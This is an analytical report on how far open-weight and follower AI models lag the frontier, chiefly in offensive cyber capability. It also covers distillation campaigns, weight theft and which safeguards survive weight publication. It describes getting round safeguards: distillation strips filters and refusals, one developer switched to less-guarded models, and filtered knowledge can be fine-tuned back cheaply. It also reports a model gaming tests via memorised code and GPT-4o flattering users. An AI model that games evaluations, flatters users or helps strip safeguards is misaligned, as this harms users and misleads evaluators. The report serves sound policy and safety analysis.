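The second test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across four sub-networks and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

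The study's headline finding is that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated attack must have been longer than seven months. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

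In its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. Its new figure is much shorter, but it comes from only two open models, and outsiders can't inspect the earlier tests. Epoch's general index shows no such narrowing over roughly the same period. The trend in hacking may differ from the overall trend, or there may be too little evidence to establish a trend.

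The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so actual computing costs may differ.

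The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one because nobody was watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its methods to bring out their best performance.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

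Kimi K3 came out in the same month as the British study, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly. On average it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, a benchmark based on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. These results compare Kimi K3 with the best closed models available at the time, so they show a gap in capability that can't be converted directly into months of lag.

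Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. At a 10% success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, the early failures might alert the defenders. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be well above or below 10%.

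### Short tasks and long operations

By October 2026 the leading open model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a separate cyber index. CAISI's parent agency estimated a lag of around four months for the same model. Estimates like these may differ partly because evaluators choose tasks of different lengths.

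GLM-5.3 looks close to the frontier on short tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* gives the counts as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 successes for the closed model, which it identifies as Mythos Preview, dating from April. On this measure, the open model nearly matched the closed one four months later. Anthropic competes with open models and benefits if people think them dangerous, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

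Open models also led another short-task comparison. A Security, an Israeli company, built practice websites with 14 planted flaws each and gave each model 100 leads to follow up, using the company's own attack software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* (November 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86%, and Gemini was the best of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models, and the models did not have to find the leads themselves.

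The gap looks different on long operations, where a model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 such attacks modelled on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. Realtid reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, though the sets of scenarios were not identical. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is near the start of that progression, its lag on long operations could be as much as eight months. Open models are improving quickly on these operations too, as none had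 completed any of Irregular's scenarios until Kimi K3 did so in August.

The evaluation company Vals AI found a similar contrast within one study in November 2026. In the first scenario, models had to break into a company's network through a public website. In the second, they had to compromise one company to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21.

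The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes OpenAI's 81% and DeepSeek's 73% as averages over the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% on the easier test and OpenAI's model about 75%, so DeepSeek trailed only on the harder one. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

Task length can't fully explain the differences in measured lag. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, most of the about fifteen benchmarks in the first version of Epoch's cyber index test the fairly narrow skill of turning a flaw into a working attack. Yet GLM-5.3 has a longer lag on that index than on Anthropic's test. Long operations probably matter more for the risk of catastrophe, since bringing down a power grid takes much more than one working exploit. But a skilled attacker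 could do the planning and leave only the short tasks to the model, in which case the shorter lag is the relevant one.

### What biases the figures

Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The effect may be large, since across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on those with private questions and four to six months behind on those with public ones. The eight-to-ten-month estimate may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

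Memorisation can help a model even when nobody has leaked the test. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed. Help Net Security reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether open or closed models gain more. Leaked or familiar material can't account for A Security's results, because that company created its practice websites specially for the test.

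Unreleased models also bias the measured lag, making it shorter than the true one. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Even when they do release a model, they have usually had the capability internally for some time. Open developers also finish their models before publishing them, which offsets part of this bias, but they have less reason to keep their best models private.

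The effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, known as *elicitation*, can make more difference than the lag between open and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure models' *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can manage. Time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, an increase equal to about ten months of progress at the measured rate.

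*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the models' token budget grew by the same factor, their performance improved by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

The low price of open models matters because AISI compared models at equal token limits, while an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. At the prices in AISI's study, the $85 for one run with Opus would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is unknown whether DeepSeek V4-Pro would keep improving on a budget that large. If it did, the lag would be shorter than the published one for anyone who could afford the tokens.

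Better tools can have an even larger effect. The consulting firm Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index averages a model's scores for finding flaws and for how far it gets through an intrusion on its own. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth of 18 models, with 13 points. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that when Booz Allen connected it to an *attack harness*, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points more. The same software might also help a leading model, so the lag between two models that both use it may not shrink, but it lets a lagging model do a particular kind of damage sooner.

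Finally, a lag measures only past progress. If open models are four months behind, they have now reached the level the frontier had four months ago, but they may take more or less than four months to reach today's frontier. The average also leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet, and those may turn out to have the longest lags. This matters most after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded, and the institute cautioned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3's near parity with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test suggests that open models repeated one narrow part of the jump within four months. Irregular's scenarios suggest that most of the progress on long operations was still out of open models' reach in October.

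### Closed followers and smaller machines

Researchers mostly measure the lag of open models, but a closed follower can hold a dangerous capability sooner. Epoch AI's published scores let us calculate the lag for individual models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both passed that level on 5 February, so Muse Spark was two months behind. Kimi K2.6, an open model released twelve days after Muse Spark, was about five months behind. xAI had hardly any lag with Grok 4, which scored 147.4 in July 2025, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 that April.

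Closed models do not always outperform open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, below the 145.8 of an open model Alibaba had released in July, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

The evidence on hacking is just as mixed. The Next Web reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 came second in Booz Allen's October 2026 ranking with 49 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tied with Moonshot's open Kimi K3 on 38. These scores suggest that xAI was close to the frontier in hacking and that Meta was level with Moonshot. Small differences in this ranking mean little, though, because the attack harness changed one model's score so much.

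The largest open models need specialised hardware, which limits who can run them privately. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. A capability can therefore reach a closed follower within a couple of months, the best open models a few months after that, and a well-equipped home computer within about a year. The number of actors grows at each stage, so small individual risks add up most at the last one.

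### Domains without a good estimate

Lags differ between domains, so a figure for one is a poor guide to another. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture, nearly twice the lag on its general index. The best score on the furniture test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. AISI says its hacking results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.

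The most serious omission is biology, where there is no good public estimate of how far open models trail in the relevant skills. A pathogen is the clearest example of a catastrophe that one actor might cause alone. These skills are harder to test than hacking skills. A computer can check within seconds whether a simulated break-in worked, but measuring how much a model helps someone work with a pathogen takes laboratory experiments, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the experiments end. Evaluators also have good reason to keep their questions private, because a list of the hardest steps would help an attacker.

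The lag in general capability can't substitute for the missing estimate of the lag in biology. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data, much as Moonshot says it did with hacking for Kimi K3.1 Pro, could make the biology lag much longer while barely changing the model's general score. Someone who trained an open model specially on biology could make the lag shorter. For similar reasons, there is no good public estimate of the lag in chemical weapons or in abilities that bear on loss of control, such as evading human oversight.

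The design of AISI's hacking study would also work in all of these domains. An evaluator would run one fixed set of tests on open and closed models of different ages, with the closed models' safeguards switched off so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. It could then publish the lag in months without releasing the questions.

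## How followers catch up

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short, given that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and many followers have less to spend. Followers catch up partly because training gets cheaper every year, researchers publish their methods and change employers, and followers buy more chips. They can also train on the outputs of the models they are trying to match, and a thief could steal a model's weights. Anyone who wants to lengthen the lag needs to know which of these matters most, because a measure that addresses one may not affect the others. For example, export controls on chips don't stop published methods from spreading, and banning accounts to prevent training on outputs doesn't make algorithms less efficient.

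### Cheaper training

The cost of training an AI model to any given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips doubled the number of calculations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the number needed to reach the same performance in image recognition about every nine months.

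Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations, known as *compute*, and the training algorithm turns that compute into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h describes how much compute a dollar buys, and f_a describes how well the algorithms use that compute. Both improve over time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can also reach higher performance.

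Suppose a leader trains with 100 units of compute, a follower with 10 and a small group with 1, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Suppose also that a dangerous capability takes 100 units at today's efficiency. The table shows how much compute each actor would need at today's efficiency to get the same results.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 10 | 1 |
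| After 25 months | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| After 50 months | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The leader has the capability now, the follower gets it after 25 months, and the small group gets it after 50. The leader meanwhile keeps its tenfold advantage over the follower. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread. Smaller actors close the gap only where extra performance stops being useful. One example is recognising handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

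The access effect is the main worry for misuse. If 100 units are enough to help someone make a pathogen, the small group's model is dangerous even if the leader has reached 10,000.

### The catch-up time

If efficiency improves k-fold a year, then after t years a given capability takes 1/k^t of the original compute. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can match the leader's original model once k^t = R, which takes

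t = ln R / ln k

years. The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10), at three illustrative rates. The last column turns the question round, and gives the compute disadvantage that efficiency gains alone would overcome in four to seven months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to catch up from a tenth of the compute | Disadvantage overcome in 4–7 months |
|---|---|---|
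| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3.9 to 10.9 times |

Cost figures from several years ago support the slowest rate. The price of image recognition fell about 3.8-fold a year. The AI company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Both figures include savings from cheaper chips, so the algorithms alone must have improved more slowly. But current models get much of their ability from later stages of training, where efficiency may improve at a different rate.

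The formula also holds the follower's compute fixed. If that compute grows g-fold a year, the catch-up time becomes ln R / ln(kg). A follower that doubles its compute every year while algorithms improve threefold would catch up in 15 months instead of 25.

Followers' growing budgets have probably mattered a great deal, because the leaders' spending has risen fast. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer still on GPT-3's budget would have needed about 2.8 years to match GPT-4.

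Most recent measurements of the lag are between four and seven months. If followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute and efficiency improves threefold a year, something else must account for 18 to 21 months of catching up. Distillation could account for all of it, but a smaller compute disadvantage would explain the short lag just as well. At the threefold rate, a follower with a little over half the leader's compute would be about six months behind without copying anything. At the sixtyfold rate, almost none of the catching up is left to explain, even if the follower has only a tenth of the leader's compute.

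Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies, since frontier developers no longer say how much compute they use, and the true lag may be longer than the measured one. The calculation therefore rules out only the simple account in which followers have a tenth of the compute and rely entirely on threefold efficiency gains.

### Published methods, staff and chips

Leaders keep many improvements in algorithms to themselves, whereas the formula assumes that a follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. A researcher who moves also knows which experiments failed, which could save the new employer a lot of compute even if the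 researcher takes no documents.

Rediscovery is easier than discovery because a released product proves that the goal is reachable. DeepSeek's R1 might be an example, since it came close to o1's performance even though OpenAI had explained little about how it trained o1. But American officials and companies say that DeepSeek copied from American models, so it is disputed how much of R1 was rediscovery. DeepSeek then published its own method, so later followers didn't have to rediscover it or copy from American models. Nobody has credibly estimated how many months followers save through published methods or by hiring staff from other developers, and companies have little reason to disclose what they learned from new employees.

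If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, halving a follower's compute adds ln 2 / ln k years to its catch-up time. That is about 7.6 months if k is 3 and 2 months if k is 60. American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, therefore delay Chinese followers much longer when algorithms improve slowly. The controls do not delay American followers such as Meta.

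Compute is also a weaker barrier for specialised tools than for general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3. They worry that biological design tools like this could help someone develop a weapon. A small actor might be able to train one without waiting for general-purpose training to become cheap.

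### How distillation works

To distil a skill such as programming, a follower writes many prompts that call for it. It sends them to the stronger model and stores the responses, which may or may not include the reasoning behind the answers. It then discards poor responses, such as programs that don't work when run, and trains the student model on the remaining pairs of prompts and responses.

The student learns to predict the teacher's response one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the *loss*

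L = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's response, and q is the probability that the student gave to that token after reading everything before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including in reply to prompts it has not seen before.

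A developer can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the model gave to every possible token, while an outsider usually gets only the finished text.

The stronger model can also help with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. This requires a great many tasks and a way to mark the attempts, and a stronger model can supply both. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to mark attempts in this way.

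### What the student learns

A student model learns far more from another model's reasoning than from just the answers, at least on easy problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the model scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. When the training included reasoning from one of three commercial models (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini), Llama scored between 52% and 55%.

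The student gained much less on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. Questions and answers alone raised its score from 1% to about 11%, and adding the reasoning raised it to only 12–16%.

These results don't show how much a large developer would gain. A model this small may be unable to solve hard problems however good its teacher is. Its starting score on GSM8K was also so low that part of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. A follower that distils into a model nearly as large as the teacher could do considerably better on hard problems, but it would start from a higher level and have less to gain on easy ones.

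Copying may also work less well on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a finance paper that considers how well distillation works, describes a known weakness of training by imitation. The student has seen only the situations its teacher got into, so once it makes a mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and likely to make another. If a student made an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Its benchmark scores could be close to the teacher's even if it had not learned to recover from errors.

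This would fit the hacking results, where open models nearly matched closed ones on short tasks and did much worse on long operations. But a follower that had less compute for reinforcement learning could show the same pattern without distilling anything. The argument is also weaker where the follower uses the stronger model to set tasks and mark attempts, because the student model then practises on its own attempts and can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

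### Whether safety behaviour transfers

Distillation lets a follower acquire a capability from a frontier model without the safeguards that the developer runs around that model, because filters, monitoring and account bans are not in the text that the student model learns from. Refusals could transfer if the training data included them, but a follower that wants capability will choose prompts that get useful answers, and it can delete any refusals. The student's behaviour then depends mainly on the safety training that the follower adds, and a careful follower can add plenty.

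Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's safeguards do not transfer when an unauthorised developer distils its models. It also reports that in Anthropic's own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic argues that this happens because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. If that is right, a frontier developer cannot keep dangerous skills from spreading just by blocking dangerous questions. But Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect, and it has a commercial interest in people regarding copies of its models as dangerous.

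One of Anthropic's own cases suggests that blocking still has some effect. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's leading model, and used an older Claude model mainly to mark the answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff switched because they thought both models had weaker safeguards.

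If the account is accurate, the weakest-link logic also applies to frontier developers, because a follower can learn from whichever leading model is least guarded. One frontier developer's lax safeguards may therefore help explain why GLM-5.3 did so well on short hacking tasks. Extra care by a single frontier developer would then do little to slow the spread of capabilities unless the others were as careful.

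### The allegations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, it told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. By April, Google, Anthropic and xAI had also made accusations, according to Mahmood, a witness before the same committee.

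Anthropic made the most detailed accusations. On 23 February it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a follower can start learning from a new frontier model almost as soon as it comes out.

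In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger distillation campaign. It attributed nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
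|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times February's total. This does not mean distillation grew twelvefold, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. The June figure for Alibaba can't simply be added, since it covers some of the same weeks.

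Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. If so, someone who tested a Kimi model through Moonshot's service could have been testing Claude without knowing it. The British study of hacking ability avoided this problem by running the open models through other hosting companies.

The US government has backed the companies. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned of campaigns to copy American models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he said the resulting products appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about what they called industrial-scale distillation. CyberScoop quotes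 them as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists six companies that the advisory named, including StepFun, which was not among Anthropic's seven. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for a training run because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

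China has rejected the accusations. The accusers have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and the American government wants to keep its country's lead. Anthropic also supports export controls and cites distillation in defending them. It argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because this progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, and copying at scale requires advanced chips.

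The allegations may still be true. Anthropic says it traced accounts through technical records, in some cases to particular researchers, and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own services. Anthropic is in the best position to count requests to Claude, but it is much less able to know what a rival did with the answers or how the rival would have done without them.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

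The number of exchanges doesn't show how many months a follower has caught up. Some exchanges never became training data for a student model. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design, which is closer to getting engineering help than to copying a model's abilities. Z.ai used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Even among exchanges used for training, a thousand responses on a skill the student lacks may improve it more than a million on things it can already do.

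The three agencies concluded that distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants to protect the country's lead, is more cautious about crediting distillation. It treats the companies' counts as unverified allegations and notes that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own engineering progress from the gains due to distillation.

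By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index, the American lead over China shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies trace the distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during the year that followed. This timing counts against the view that distillation explains most of China's progress, but it isn't decisive, because earlier copying may have gone undocumented, and the gap might have widened even more in 2025 without distillation.

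The closest thing to an estimate comes from Gan, whose model of two racing countries includes a term for what the follower learns from the leader. The follower moves at speed a + δG, where a is its own progress, G is its distance behind, and δG is what it picks up from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. Catching up therefore takes longer than the *raw lead*, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. With u = δG/a at the moment the leader stops, the model gives

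catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that learned nothing from the leader would have u = 0 and a ratio of 1. Gan takes a catch-up time of about 12 months and a raw lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project. A six-month lead gives a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. About 80% (3.9/4.9) of the follower's initial speed would then come from learning from the leader. That share is about 94% with a four-month lead and about 58% with an eight-month lead.

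These shares are large, but they follow from the assumed catch-up time. If the AI Futures Project had proposed a catch-up time equal to the raw lead, the same formula would have put the leader's contribution at zero. Gan acknowledges that the share is implied by the model rather than measured directly. The term δG also covers everything the follower learns from the leader, so even a reliable value would not separate the effect of distillation from that of published methods or staff moves.

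A developer could get a better estimate by training two copies of the same model with the same compute, one with the distilled data and one without, and comparing their scores. If the distilled data added 5 points on Epoch AI's index, that would equal about four months of progress at the frontier, which gains about 15 points a year. The followers are best placed to run this comparison but have no reason to publish it. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation delivered "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but Anthropic did not express the benefit in months.

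### Theft of weights

Theft would let a follower skip training. Whoever stole a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, and could have the capability before the developer released the model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The stolen copy could have as few safeguards as a modified open-weight model, though far fewer people would probably have it. The main protection against theft is the frontier developer's security.

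## What changes when weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. The only precautions that come with the weights are those built into them.

### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | In a closed service | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can ask who customers are and turn some away | Anyone can download the file |
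| Monitoring | The developer can look for suspicious patterns of use | Nobody else sees the requests to a private copy |
| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave that software out |
| Bans | The developer can close an abuser's account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | The developer can correct the model for every user | Anyone can keep the uncorrected version |
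| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies still work |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | The refusals last until someone trains them out |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that developers lose the ability to withdraw a model once they publish its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

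Some protection remains, because many people use open models through hosting companies. A host can check its customers, run filters and close accounts, which may be enough to stop a careless abuser. A determined abuser can look for a host that does none of this, or rent hardware and run the model privately, though renting enough hardware for the largest models is expensive.

### Why later care stops counting

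Once a developer has published a model's weights, extra care mostly makes its next model safer. Suppose a company publishes weights in January and learns in March that the model gives real help with making a pathogen. It can warn governments and ask websites to take the file down, which would make the model harder to find, but it can do nothing about the copies people already have.

The danger from a published model can also grow as people invent better attack software and ways to fine-tune. Tests before release measure only what the model can do with the tools available at the time. But a model's hacking skill loses value as defenders repair the flaws it can find, while instructions for making a pathogen would stay useful for much longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as calling the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and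 irreversible risk of misuse". The release is irreversible, but how long the risk persists depends partly on how quickly people fix their software.

One developer's decision to publish also overrides any decision by others to withhold, which is the situation behind the unilateralist's curse. Copies cross borders, so the model reaches even countries whose governments would have forbidden the release. Because a developer can publish later but can't undo publication, one that is unsure has a good reason to wait for more evidence.

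### Filtering the training data

Keeping a model from ever learning dangerous material is the most promising protection that can be built into its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

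The researchers' filter first searched for words from a list of biological terms. In the main stage of training, they removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the total. In the shorter final stage, the strict version of the filter also removed every flagged document, about 9.4% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed to about 5%. This review took less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

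The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind. They first had to remove many questions, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. When the models could not compare the options side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

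O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the filtered knowledge, which is the important test for open weights. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights). The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and their protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so someone modifying the model is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

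Still, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the safeguard in 10,000 steps at under $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text to train on. Getting that text is probably the main obstacle. The biology text in the study came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A government could assemble one, but an amateur working alone probably could not.

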